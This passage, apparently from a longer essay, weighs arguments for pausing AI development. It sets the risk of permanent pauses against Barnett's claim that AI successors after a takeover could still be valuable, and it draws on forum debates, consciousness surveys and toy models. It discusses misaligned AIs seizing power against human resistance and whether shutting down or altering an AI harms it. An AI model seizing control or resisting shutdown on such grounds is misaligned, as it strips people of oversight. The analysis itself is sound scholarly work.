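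wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, gives an economic reason to fear that a pause would not end. The post, published on the forum LessWrong on 30 November, attributes AI progress to two forces: the steady improvement of computer chips and a rapid rise in investment. Investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress, and restarting would be difficult. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk.

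An AI winter could be long without being permanent. Chips would keep improving, as wolajacy accepts, and in the model a fifty-year winter loses only about a twenty-millionth of the future, though fifty years would be a very long time for people alive now. The winter would count heavily against a pause on cosmic grounds only if it made it less likely that anyone ever tried again.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, also on LessWrong, KatjaGrace (2026) thinks there is a low chance that AI development would not restart for an extremely long time. KatjaGrace compares refusing to stop for that reason to being on fire and refusing to be put out for fear of never being warm again, and argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. This is a fair point about the very long run, but Germany abandoned nuclear power while knowing its benefits,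 and people can keep a ban like that for generations.

Competition is a stronger reason to expect pauses to end. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI development. In its baseline case, a rival needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause but less than six after two years of compliance. The agreement can support a review no later than about 19 months in, or 25 months if the parties also match each other's safety research. A pause that collapses so soon has little chance of becoming permanent. It may also end before the safety research is done, which would reduce *r* as well as *q*.

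Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that governments can monitor large collections of chips more easily than research on algorithms. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes an agreement becomes more dangerous, which could limit how long the agreement lasts. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Green-lighting is harder to arrange between countries, partly because inspectors might need to see secret algorithms, but an agreement without it would have no orderly way to end.

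The chance that a pause becomes permanent therefore depends on its design. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends pauses by a single company that resumes training if others do not follow its example, so such a pause has a built-in end unless it spreads. Irving concedes that companies would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were responding, and that they seldom act on such evidence.

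*Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) describes a group of plans for a much longer global pause, ideally lasting decades. Some would use the time for research on alignment or on raising human intelligence, while others would "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. In the latter, a high *q* is partly intended. Someone who puts *s* at 0 and expects a 75 percent chance of takeover might accept the risk of a permanent pause, but at *s* = 0.9 the same person should reject any such plan with more than about a 7 percent chance of lasting forever.

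## The argument that replacement by AI is not like extinction by asteroid

Bostrom's comparison of risk and delay works best for a disaster such as a huge asteroid, which would end civilization for good. Matthew Barnett, who favours accelerating AI, argues that it applies differently to an AI takeover, because the AIs would still be there afterwards. If he is right, people who want to delay AI for the sake of the far future need to explain why a future run by AIs would be worse than one run by humans, which he thinks they rarely do.

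Barnett raised the point in February 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts he began in 2020. He developed it in a 2025 essay, "The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions", and restated it in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), where he describes an AI takeover as a "catastrophe of replacement". He addressed all three to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the better objections come from readers' comments on these pieces.

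### The argument in five steps

The 2025 essay begins with what Barnett calls the standard case for delay. It combines Bostrom's claim that a small cut in existential risk outweighs a long delay with the claim that slowing AI down would cut existential risk, because researchers would have longer to make it safe. Barnett's reply runs as follows:

1. An asteroid that killed everyone, and kept complex life from recovering, would leave no civilization and destroy all the value of the long-term future.
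2. An AI takeover that killed everyone would leave the AIs, which could build a civilization of their own and settle space.
3. An impartial utilitarian may not favour a being because of its species, or because of its substrate, the material its mind runs on.
4. The far-future case for delay therefore needs a further premise, that an AI civilization would be worth less than a human one.
5. Advocates of delay seldom give evidence for such a premise. Barnett concludes that they mostly rely on an unstated preference for the human species as a category.

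Step 4 is a logical point that would hold even if every advocate of delay had an excellent reason to think an AI civilization worthless. Step 5 is a guess about what those advocates believe, and it would be wrong if they had such a reason but hadn't written it down. Barnett calls the preference speciesist, meaning that it treats species as morally important in itself. In the comments he compares it to the view of a nationalist who cares more about the survival of the nation than about the people who live in it.

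Barnett grants that someone could build a consistent utilitarian case for delay, for instance on the premise that AIs will not be conscious in a way that matters, or that misaligned ones would cause immense suffering. But he complains that he has seen very few writers defend such premises and then connect them to delay. He claims only that enough effective altruists make the standard case for it to be a common line of reasoning, not that most of them do. He also does not claim in the essay that AI-run futures would be about as good as human-run ones, though he finds this plausible.

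Barnett also calls the death of everyone alive a disaster, whatever the AIs go on to do. In the 2026 post, he would clearly accept a one-year delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. He reaches this conclusion by weighing deaths from AI against deaths from diseases that AI might cure, without counting a billion-year future on either side.

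### What would be left afterwards

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Barnett's 2024 post, thinks that if all intelligent life on Earth died out, it would probably evolve again within 300 million years. At the rate Ord gives for galaxies passing out of reach, a delay that long would lose about 6 percent of them. Anyone who counts an asteroid strike as a total loss, even though intelligent life could evolve again, is therefore assuming that the next intelligent species would achieve nothing, which is also a judgement about successors. Barnett avoids this problem by choosing an asteroid so destructive that complex life never recovers. His contrast with AI replacement is sound for that asteroid, but a strike that some complex life survived would be closer to an AI takeover than he suggests.

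Some disasters involving AI would leave no AIs behind. Toby Tremlett points out, in a comment on Barnett's 2026 post, that somebody might use AI to develop a biological weapon and kill everyone before AIs could survive without humans. The power stations would then fail, and the AIs would stop running. The asteroid comparison fits this case, and the value of AI successors is irrelevant to it.

Vasco Grilo answered Tremlett with a guess that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years is only one in ten million. On Bostrom's premises even that is not negligible, since a ten-year pause would repay its own delay by removing a tenth of it. (A pause on new models would do little, though, about the misuse of those already released.)

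Dylan Richardson, commenting on the same post, doubts that the AIs left by a takeover would build a civilization. Richardson thinks they might have only brief mental states that form and end with each task, and gives this a 50 percent chance, but calls that number a random guess. But an AI does not need continuous experience to build things. Systems with fleeting experiences, or none, might still settle the galaxy, though their civilization would contain little that a utilitarian values. Richardson's doubt is therefore a better reason to lower *s* than to expect an empty universe.

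### Whose values count

Several readers of the 2025 essay rejected its third step. One wrote that humans care about many things and AIs will probably not care about the same ones, so a universe under AI control would be worse by our standards. Barnett asked whose standards these were, since a single person, the present generation and the whole species over time all want different things, and his own preferences differ from those of most people. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments, to see whether the arguments then seem to favour an arbitrary group. He also argued that future AIs would not be random samples from all possible minds, since human data and human training methods will shape them.

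Another reader suspected Barnett of assuming moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If there were, an AI might be as likely as a human to discover them. Barnett replied that he is not a realist and was only applying ordinary utilitarianism, which gives no weight to rocks because they have neither well-being nor preferences. In the tradition of Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer, it also gives no weight to a being's species. He conceded that utilitarianism is arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral standpoint. The two ended by agreeing that they cared about different things.

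Barnett's North American test works against people who want humans to own the future because they are human, but not against people who think an AI future would contain less friendship, curiosity or joy. They may value these things wherever they occur, and use "human values" only as a name for what humans happen to care about. If so, they are no more favouring humans than a Canadian who opposes torture is favouring Canadians. But this defence against the charge of speciesism relies on a prediction that AIs would produce less of what is good than humans would. That prediction is the missing premise about *s*, and it needs evidence.

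One reader argued instead that people alive now have inherited duties from the past and owe something to the next generation, so they have no right to give away that generation's influence to AI systems. This could justify caution even if AI successors were just as valuable as humans. But the argument is not utilitarian, and the reader thought such duties were much weaker towards people in the distant future, so the enormous populations in Bostrom's estimate do not support it.

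### Uploaded humans and the charge of speciesism

Many people who fear an AI takeover would welcome a future full of emulated humans, whose minds run on computers. A commenter on the 2025 essay mentioned Holden Karnofsky as a writer who has described such a future, and inferred that people who would welcome it are not trying to preserve human genes. *Unpicking extinction* describes a similar position held by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger of AI takeover. He values the kind of complexity that humans create and expects most AI designs to leave a universe with much less of it, but his view does not depend on keeping biological humans.

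Barnett accepted that genes might not be what matters. He widened "species" to include faithful digital copies of biologically evolved minds, and argued that someone who prefers these copies to other AIs still makes a distinction that an impartial utilitarian would not.

That reply makes the charge less persuasive. A copy that works like a human brain is more likely to feel pleasure and pain than an AI of unknown design, and a utilitarian can prefer it for that reason alone. To test whether someone is a speciesist in Barnett's widened sense, one would have to ask them to choose between the copies and AIs known to be just as happy and just as good at making others happy. Some people would still choose the copies, but others would have no preference, and Barnett's description would not fit them.

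*A reflection on the posts I have written* discusses a survey of effective altruists in which people who gave AI risk a lower priority also agreed less with an item about digital minds. One would expect the opposite if prejudice against artificial minds were behind the worry about AI. However, the correlation is weak evidence about any individual's reasons, and people can give AI risk a high priority without wanting a delay.

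In his 2024 post Barnett had himself listed about a dozen possible reasons why effective altruists preferred safety to acceleration. An implicit belief in human supremacy was only one of them. Others were that AIs might not be conscious, that humans might be kinder, and that a delay keeps options open. The replies contained some of these reasons too:

- Ben Millwood argued that we more or less know that humans are conscious and capable of good, and do not yet know this about AIs. Millwood therefore wanted to find out whether they would be worthy successors before giving them power. Barnett answered that factory farming, slavery and war are also evidence about humans, and that AIs seem to have the same potential for good.
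- emre kaplan argued that the change would probably be irreversible, and that making "utopia" 2 percent more likely matters far more than reaching it ten years earlier. Barnett thought the same reasoning would have told people to delay the Industrial Revolution. Michael_PJ replied that caution might have been right even then, given what people knew at the time.
- The commenter kokotajlod thought that few effective altruists are strict hedonistic utilitarians, and that this is roughly enough to explain why they have not become accelerationists.

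None of these reasons depends on species mattering in itself. The last also weakens the accusation of inconsistency, because people who are not strict utilitarians can care about things that strict utilitarianism leaves out without contradicting themselves. One reader of the 2025 essay did have the preference Barnett described, but stated it openly, saying that he or she valued human civilization above an AI civilization that had killed everyone.

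### The wish that humanity should continue

Preference utilitarians think that what matters is whether beings get what they want, rather than how happy they are. A commenter on the 2025 essay used this view to argue against Barnett. Nearly everyone alive wants humanity to continue, and a preference utilitarian has to count that wish like any other. Future AIs don't exist yet, so they want nothing, and if nobody ever creates them, they will have no wishes that go unmet.

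The commenter compared humanity to a couple deciding whether to have a baby or get a robot. Neither the baby nor the robot would suffer from never existing, but the couple wants a baby, which is a reason to have one. The comparison relies on the procreation asymmetry, the view that failing to create a happy being wrongs nobody, whereas creating a miserable one does harm.

Barnett replied that anyone who cares about the preferences of people now alive must count all of those preferences, including the wish to live longer and see their parents live longer. He thinks these wishes favour acceleration if the risk from AI is fairly low. He also doubted that the wish for humanity to continue is very strong, because people who cared more about the species than about themselves would save most of their income for future generations, and few do.

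The evidence about saving is weak, as the commenter pointed out. A family that saved half its income would barely affect whether humanity survives, so it makes sense to spend the money even if the family cares a great deal about humanity's survival. A better test would be a vote on whether to accept a significantly higher chance of extinction in exchange for a few extra years of life, and the commenter thought the result would be predictable.

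Another reader argued that the procreation asymmetry does not make the AIs' welfare irrelevant. If somebody will exist in the future either way, it still matters whether their wishes go unfulfilled, so we have to compare the lives of future humans with those of future AIs. The first commenter answered that creating nobody is also an option. That seems correct in principle, but it is not an option in a debate about pausing, where both sides expect the future to contain either humans or AIs.

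People's wish for humanity to continue gives a preference utilitarian a reason to fear replacement by AI, and counting people's wishes equally is not speciesist. But this reason is smaller than the one in Bostrom's argument, which counts everyone who might ever live. It counts a single strong wish held by about eight billion people, alongside their other wishes, so it cannot justify a delay of millions of years and might not justify a delay of ten years.

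### Replacement by the next generation

Barnett compares replacement by AIs to the replacement of one human generation by the next. Everyone now alive will die, and people who do not yet exist will run the world. The present generation's particular wishes and values will disappear with them, but hardly anyone thinks this makes the future worthless. In both cases, he argues, one intelligent group dies out and another carries on civilization.

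A complete change of individuals does not by itself make the future less valuable. Barring great medical advances, everyone now alive will be dead by the year 3000, even if AI never replaces humanity. This refutes the simple argument for delay that an AI future would be worthless to us because nobody now alive would be in it.

The fact that children eventually replace their parents does not show that all replacements are equally good. One commenter pointed out that generations share genes and a culture, so each can expect the next to care about many of the same things. Barnett thinks it is unclear whether future generations of AIs would do much worse by impartial standards, and again points to their human training data. How much AIs will resemble us is an empirical question, which the comparison with children does not settle.

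Generational turnover is also gradual. Parents raise the people who will replace them and usually live alongside them for decades, whereas an AI takeover might kill everyone in a week. If all the twenty-year-olds murdered everyone older than themselves, one generation would have replaced another, but not through ordinary turnover. Barnett compares AI takeover to generational turnover only in what is left in the long run, and he does not use the comparison to excuse the killing a takeover might involve.

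He also mentions the mass extinctions of the past, none of which ended complex life. Grilo adds, in a comment on the 2026 post, that the dinosaurs might well have objected to their extinction, though it may have helped mammals, and eventually humans, to emerge. Those who are about to disappear may be poor judges of what comes next, but humans are also poor judges of the dinosaurs' extinction because they benefited from it. The example shows that a replacement can turn out well by the standards of the replacements, but the same would probably be true of a takeover by AIs that made nothing but paperclips.

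### A century of utopia or two years of misery

One of the readers who wanted to defend delay without utilitarianism appealed to common sense, according to which human extinction would be extremely bad. Barnett answered with a thought experiment:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | Get 100 more years, in a utopia | Get two more years, which are brutal and hellish |
| How they die | Peacefully and without pain | Painfully |
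| Who comes next | A race of sentient aliens | An entirely new set of biological humans |

Barnett suspects that most people would think A far better than B, even though humanity goes extinct in A and survives in B. He concludes that avoiding extinction is nowhere near the main thing people care about. He adds that this choice does not directly resemble the one about AI.

He is probably right about what people would choose, although he is only guessing. A preference for A would show that people do not value the survival of the species above everything else, since they would give it up for 98 more years, a happy life and a painless death. It would not show that they think species survival is unimportant, because they could value it highly and still value those three things more when combined.

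A cleaner experiment would vary only whether aliens or new humans come next, with everyone getting the utopian century and the painless death either way. People who chose the humans, even after learning that the aliens would live equally good lives, would have the preference Barnett describes. His own version doesn't distinguish them from people who don't mind which comes next, because members of both groups could choose A.

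For a total utilitarian, one century matters little compared with the long future, so the choice depends on whether the aliens or the humans would go on to create more well-being. Barnett stipulates that the aliens are sentient but doesn't say how well they live, which a total utilitarian would need to know before choosing, just as with AI successors.

The experiment is also hard to reconcile with step 5. If most people care little about the species as such, a preference for it probably isn't why ordinary people favour a pause. Barnett answers that effective altruists are unusual in caring so much about extinction. That may be true, but most of them would presumably choose A as well.

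### How close to equal the two futures must be

The first commenter on the 2025 essay objected that "AI civilization has comparable moral value to human civilization" is a very strong claim, and that Barnett had given no evidence for it. Barnett replied that there was equally little evidence for the opposite claim, so the right response was to suspend judgement. (Whether ignorance can justify treating the two futures as equal is a separate problem.)

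Barnett does not need the claim to reach step 4, because he can say that advocates of delay have left out a premise without knowing whether that premise is true. But he needs something like the claim to support the 2026 post's further conclusion that replacement would be a local, short-term disaster for the people alive at the time, not an astronomical one.

Denkenberger made this objection in a comment on that post, arguing that Barnett's conclusion holds only if the two futures differ in value by less than one part in a billion, and probably by far less. Barnett quotes a figure of 10²³ future lives from Bostrom. With that figure, if an AI civilization were 1 percent worse than a human one, the difference would be equivalent to 10²¹ lives, more than a hundred billion times the number of people now alive. For the difference to be as small as eight billion lives, *s* would have to differ from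 1 by only about one part in 12 trillion. An AI civilization could also be 1 percent better than a human one, and then the astronomical stakes would favour replacement.

Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now may only postpone it. If humans are going to lose control eventually, a pause gives them some extra time in charge, and the far future is much the same either way. Denkenberger agreed that humans would probably lose control in the end, but thought that even a small chance of keeping control would make the stakes astronomical.

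How small a chance is enough depends on what it is compared with. Ana's pause lowers the risk of takeover by five percentage points. Suppose she thinks that in 99 percent of the cases where the pause prevents a takeover, humans later lose control anyway, to AIs that are no better. The lasting reduction is then only 0.05 percentage points. If *s* is 0 and the future lasts a billion years, that is still worth half a million years of delay. Denkenberger suggested that the stakes would stay astronomical even if eventual loss of control were 99.9999999 percent likely. If the future could hold 10²³ lives, the pause would then still save about 5 trillion of them on average, hundreds of times the present population. But it would be worth only about 18 days of delay, so a ten-year pause would lose far more future lives than it saved.

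Barnett's reply therefore holds only if it is nearly certain that humans will lose control whatever happens now. He would say that the burden of proof lies with those who claim a lasting effect, and that most people doubt such claims in other areas of policy. Pablo, responding to the 2024 post, gave one reason to expect a lasting effect here, which is that the first generation to create AI as capable as humans seems to have much more influence than the millionth generation will over how much artificial sentience exists in a trillion years.

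The postponement argument also does little to distinguish replacement by AI from extinction by asteroid. If it succeeds, it succeeds even when AI successors are worthless, because a pause would only delay the same worthless future a little. It applies to asteroids too, since deflecting one does not protect humanity from the next. It resembles Thorstad's point that people today can mostly change only the risk in their own century. Someone who accepts it has a reason to distrust all arguments that appeal to the distant future, including those for deflecting asteroids.

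Step 4 does not depend on any of this. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years applies unchanged to an engineered plague that leaves nobody behind, human or artificial. Advocates of delay who use the figure for an AI takeover, without mentioning the civilization the AIs would build, implicitly set *s* at 0. They may have good reasons for this, but they cannot justify it by comparing the takeover to an asteroid impact.

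## What AI successors might be worth, and whether waiting would improve them

Estimates of *s* vary widely because they depend on whether AI successors would be conscious or would matter morally for some other reason, whether their lives would go well, and whether they would create value on purpose or only as a by-product of pursuing something else. Someone can be optimistic about one of these questions and pessimistic about another. For instance, AIs might be conscious but miserable, or happy but so few that nearly all of space went to waste.

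Suppose Ben gives successors a 50 percent chance of being conscious. He thinks their future would be half as good as a human-directed one if they were conscious and worthless if they were not, so his average *s* is 0.25. If he came to believe that conscious successors would experience more suffering than enjoyment, and valued that future at −0.5, his average would drop to −0.25, even though he still gave them a 50 percent chance of being conscious.

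### Consciousness

Barnett's 2024 essay makes one of the fullest cases for a high *s*. He suspects that consciousness arises naturally in any sufficiently complex mind. Many people think octopuses and humans are both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved twice independently, it is probably not a rare accident. Barnett adds that most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which AIs could share, rather than by anything peculiar to biology.

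He thinks AIs' experiences could count even if their goals were not admirable. He compares an AI that wants a paperclip with a person who wants a luxury wristwatch. Neither desire is noble, but satisfying either one could feel good to whoever has it.

The octopus example gives Barnett only limited support. It suggests that very different brains can produce consciousness, but it does not show that computers can, because octopuses and humans are both animals with neurons and bodies to keep alive. One reader of the essay described another reason for doubt, without endorsing it. Many people who fear AI think of intelligence as the ability to find effective ways to reach a goal, and regard consciousness, joy and curiosity as separate features that humans happen to have. On this view, an AI could become far more intelligent than humans without acquiring any of them.

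Experts mostly think conscious AI is possible. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. The median respondent thought it 90 percent likely that such minds are possible in principle. The median estimate of the chance that someone will create one was 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

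A larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues covered 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), respondents' median estimates were a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI will have subjective experience by 2034. In both groups, the median date for a 50 percent chance was 2050, the same as in the smaller survey.

People who attend consciousness conferences seem more doubtful. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) reports 247 responses from people recruited through two such conferences in 2025. Asked which groups contain some conscious members, 14 respondents (6 percent) chose current AI systems and 97 (39 percent) chose future ones. The question had no option for unsure respondents, so some who didn't choose future AI may have been undecided. The 39 percent is also a share of respondents,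 so it is hard to compare with the median probabilities in the other surveys.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, assessed particular systems instead of asking for forecasts. Their model uses 206 indicators, such as whether a system represents itself differently from other things. For most of these, experts estimated how likely each system was to have the property. The model then updates the probability of consciousness under each of 13 theories and informal views, and averages the results, giving more weight to the views that another group of experts found more plausible.

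Shiller and colleagues found that the evidence was against language models from 2024 being conscious, but not decisively. It was much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and on some of the 13 views it favoured consciousness in the language models. The same method strongly favoured consciousness in chickens. The researchers urge caution about the exact probabilities. The language models they assessed are also already old, and a civilization that had spread across the galaxy might run on machines of a completely different design.

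Successors without conscious experience might still have desires, knowledge and achievements. For a preference utilitarian, satisfying those desires could be enough to make their future valuable. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a philosophical commentary from 2024, tests this idea by asking how many people would want a much longer life if they had to spend the extra years like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything they did. They might write superbly or master the piano, but neither they nor anyone else would ever consciously enjoy the results. The commentary's prediction that few people would accept seems right. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents also doubted that a computer without experience could have welfare, although Caviola and Saad think the opposing arguments may deserve more attention than they got.

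Greaves pointed out that unconscious successors could create conscious beings, so *s* might not be 0 even if we were certain that the AIs themselves felt nothing.

### Happy or miserable lives

Caviola and Saad asked respondents to imagine that someone creates the first digital mind by 2040, using machine learning, and to rate the total welfare of all digital minds ten years later. The scale ran from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The 52 people who answered gave a median rating of 5 and a mean of 4.4, and a fifth of them expected more bad than good.

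The optimists thought developers might design AIs to be happy, perhaps because happy AIs would work better. They also thought digital minds might be able to remove their own bad experiences. The pessimists expected people to treat AIs as tools, give them tedious work and ignore any suffering during training.

Many of the pessimists' reasons assume that humans would still be in charge. AIs that had taken over would not have neglectful owners, so their lives might go better than the survey suggests. But they might mistreat one another. One reader of Paul Christiano's 2018 essay on AI successors pointed out that pain seems to have evolved because it is useful for controlling behaviour. A superintelligence that needed vast numbers of workers might find it useful too, and if it did not care about suffering, it would have no reason to look for a kinder method. A reader of Barnett's essay thought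 that clever AIs would have little need for pain, but that fear and stress might still help them work. If AIs that suffered in these ways filled the galaxy, *s* could be well below 0.

Since *s* measures the value of AI successors relative to a human-directed future, whose value is set at 1, it also depends on how conscious AIs would fare under humans. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if humans create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them become a threat. Some methods of keeping an AI safe, such as shutting it down or altering its memory and preferences, could harm it if it is conscious. If humans controlled billions of conscious AIs in this way, a human-directed future would be worse than most people imagine, and *s* would be higher as long as that future was still better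 than nothing.

### Value on purpose or by accident

Christiano thinks people are too quick to compare AIs to children. They imagine AI descendants spreading through the universe and making their own strange art, and feel they should be pleased for the AIs. He thinks comparing AIs to corporations is just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising its profit, or some quantity that was once related to profit. He accepts that this could be valuable but sees no obvious reason to expect it.

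In the comments on his essay, Christiano adds that an AI with bad goals would probably not create much value by accident. Suppose an AI wants the universe to contain a certain kind of object, and these objects turn out to be conscious and to enjoy themselves. He still expects the total value to be small, because nobody would be trying to make their experiences good.

Christiano also warns against confusing an AI that deserves kindness with an AI that deserves power. A toddler's pain matters, for example, but that is no reason to let a toddler run a country. People who argue that we should care about the welfare of AIs may be right, but it doesn't follow that we should welcome whatever the AIs would do with the galaxy. He fears that developers will make AIs that are very good at winning sympathy, and that people who doubt such AIs will seem monstrous.

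Even so, he puts *s* above 0. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an AI that does what people want. If extinction has a value of 0, such a successor must have an *s* above 0.9. He believes that some AIs with goals of their own would qualify. When pressed for a number, he guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs might recover 25 percent of the value lost by building them, which is roughly an average *s* of 0.25. He added that more thought could move the figure to 0 or above 90 percent.

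Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate is much lower. In a 2009 essay on the fragility of value, he argued that a future that preserved nearly all human values could still be worth almost nothing if it left one out. For example, a civilization that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. His colleague Nate Soares has forecast that a misaligned superintelligence would most likely produce a future with little or no consciousness, even if its machines achieved a great deal.

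Barnett expects AIs to have much less alien goals, because developers train them largely on human writing. They should pick up human ideas about what is valuable, even if they don't end up with exactly human preferences. He concedes that an AI could learn these ideas without caring about them. If Yudkowsky is right that value is fragile, even values close to human ones might not be enough, since a small difference could cause most of the loss that a large one would. But humans also differ from one another in what they value, so if any small difference were enough to make a future bad, many human futures would be bad too.

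Barnett also argues that humans set a low standard for AI successors to meet. Few people are total utilitarians. Most want to preserve wild nature despite the suffering of wild animals, and many eat animals raised in factory farms. He expects people who control powerful AIs to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Their economy would use conscious AIs if those were the cheapest workers and unconscious ones if not, and an economy run by AIs would do the same. Happiness that is a by-product of work would then be about equally common in both futures.

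Ryan Greenblatt replied that by-products would hardly matter. He expects nearly all the value in a large future to come from people who deliberately try to create it, because a computer built to produce the best possible experiences would do vastly more good than a factory that happened to have feelings. In his view, the value of the future therefore depends on how many people would want to use resources this way after long reflection, and very little on the habits of the average consumer.

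Greenblatt thinks a minority could be enough. Suppose people who want status own 90 percent of all wealth, and careful altruists own the rest. The status-seekers might spend their money on land on Earth or the prettiest stars, leaving distant computing power cheap for the altruists to buy. There might be altruists among AIs too, but he expects their idea of a good experience to differ from his. Even if the human and AI civilizations were both trying to create good experiences, he guesses that one could easily achieve 100 times less value per unit of computing power by the other's standards, which alone could put *s* at 0.01.

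Barnett objected that selfish happiness is worth as much as happiness created out of altruism. This is true of each happy mind, but Greenblatt's point is about the number of happy minds. Ten billion people enjoying themselves would take up a tiny part of the galaxy, and purely selfish people have no reason to fill the rest. Barnett thinks population size could count in favour of unaligned AIs, since they might be far more numerous, while humans with well-behaved AIs might remain a small and very rich population.

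Another commenter argued for human control with a toy model. It assumes a million possible sets of values, of which humanity holds a thousand, including yours. If humans stay in charge and divide resources equally among their values, yours get a thousandth of the resources. If AIs draw their values at random from the million, your values' expected share is only a millionth, so *s* is 0.001 by your standards. The result depends on the random draw, which Barnett's point about training data gives us reason to doubt. If the AIs took half their values from humanity's thousand, your values' expected share would be about one part in 2,000, and *s* would be about 0.5.

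Greenblatt is probably right that deliberate effort would outweigh accidents, if anyone with substantial resources makes the effort. We can largely only guess how many humans would. He points out that the richest people already devote a large part of their wealth to what they call altruism, but this is weak evidence of what their descendants would do with a galaxy. His argument also applies to AIs. If humans would use 10 percent of their resources to create good lives, and AIs would use 5 percent equally well, *s* would be close to 0.5 even if everything else the AIs did was worthless.

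### Whether the good behaviour of present AIs will last

Today's AI systems are mostly polite and helpful, which could be a sign of what their successors will be like. In the November 2026 discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, Patel said an important point of dispute was how relevant this is. They considered whether superintelligent AIs would be more like descendants or invaders, and whether AIs would become less nice as they grew more powerful. Kokotajlo thinks misaligned AIs will probably be in charge within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. He does not think it likely that everyone will be dead by then, so his forecast is compatible with many kinds of AI rule.

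*Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the difficulty of alignment, accepts that the apparent niceness of a model such as Anthropic's Claude is some evidence in favour of current language models, but says it tells us little about future AIs. Language models get much of their character from pretraining, in which they learn to predict text that is mostly by humans. The essay says that this is safer than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns a reward, and that many of the reasons for confidence have been weakening over time. If so, Barnett's argument from human training data is weakening too.

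Even if AIs kept treating humans well, that would only be indirect evidence about *s*, since they could look after every living person and still fill the rest of the universe with unconscious machinery.

None of the surveys asked what a civilization of AI successors would be worth. From the same evidence, an optimist could put the chance of conscious successors at 90 percent and the value of a future with them at 0.9, which gives an *s* of 0.81. A pessimist could put the chance of consciousness at 50 percent and accept Greenblatt's factor of 100, which gives 0.005. With Ana and Ben's probabilities of takeover, the optimist should accept a pause if its chance of becoming permanent is at most about 1 percent, and the pessimist should accept one if that chance is at most about 5 percent. Proof that the successors would be conscious would change the estimates to 0.9 and 0.01, which are no closer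 together, because the two would still disagree about what conscious AIs would do with the future.

### A pause that improves the successors

The model has so far treated *s* as a fixed number that people try to estimate. But it depends on which AIs take over, and a pause could change that. Researchers might use the time to learn which systems are conscious, how to give them better lives, or how to make them care about the welfare of others even if attempts to control them fail. (They might also learn what *s* is, which is a different benefit.)

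Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover, and a pause would do nothing to lower it. However, the AIs that took over after the pause would run a future worth 0.6 instead of 0.3. The gain is the probability of takeover multiplied by the rise in *s*:

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

That is 6 percent of the value of a human-directed future, slightly more than the 5 percent Ana's pause gains at *s* = 0 by halving a 10 percent risk. If the future lasts a billion years, it would justify about 60 million years of delay.

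The gain would be the same if *s* rose from 1 to 1.3. Someone who thinks AI successors would be better than humans can therefore still want to wait if waiting would improve those successors.

A pause might also make takeover less likely, which such a person would regret. If it lowers the probability by *r*, and raises *s* by *g* in the takeovers that still happen, the gain before subtracting the cost of delay is

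*r*(1 − *s*) + (*p* − *r*)*g*.

The table uses a pause that lowers the risk of takeover from 20 to 15 percent.

| *s* without a pause | Gain if *s* stays the same | Gain if *s* rises by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 1.5 | −0.025 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.005 |

A person who puts *s* at 1.5 would oppose this pause if it only prevented takeovers, but should support it if it also improves the successors that do arrive. The value lost by preventing some takeovers outweighs the value gained by improving the others only when *s* is above 1.9.

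The improvement matters most for people who think AIs are almost certain to replace humanity eventually. If succession is 95 percent likely whatever anyone does, raising *s* by 0.1 adds 0.095 to the expected value. The calculation is the same whether the AIs seize control or humans give it to them, as long as the pause improves the successors in either case.

### Successors that seize power

There is some reason to expect AIs that take over by force to be worse than most of the AIs people could have built. An AI that overrides the wishes of eight billion people has shown how little it cares about those wishes, and it may care no more about the minds it creates later. Greenblatt therefore thinks we should ask how training would have shaped the AIs that go on to seize power against human resistance, rather than what the average AI would value.

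To see how strong the effect could be, suppose developers are equally likely to build a considerate AI, with an *s* of 0.8, or an indifferent one, with an *s* of 0.1. The average *s* is 0.45. Suppose also that the considerate AI would seize power 2 percent of the time and the indifferent one 20 percent. Indifferent AIs would then carry out ten of every eleven takeovers, and the average *s* after a takeover would be only 0.16. Someone who admires the AIs they talk to every day could consistently accept both averages.

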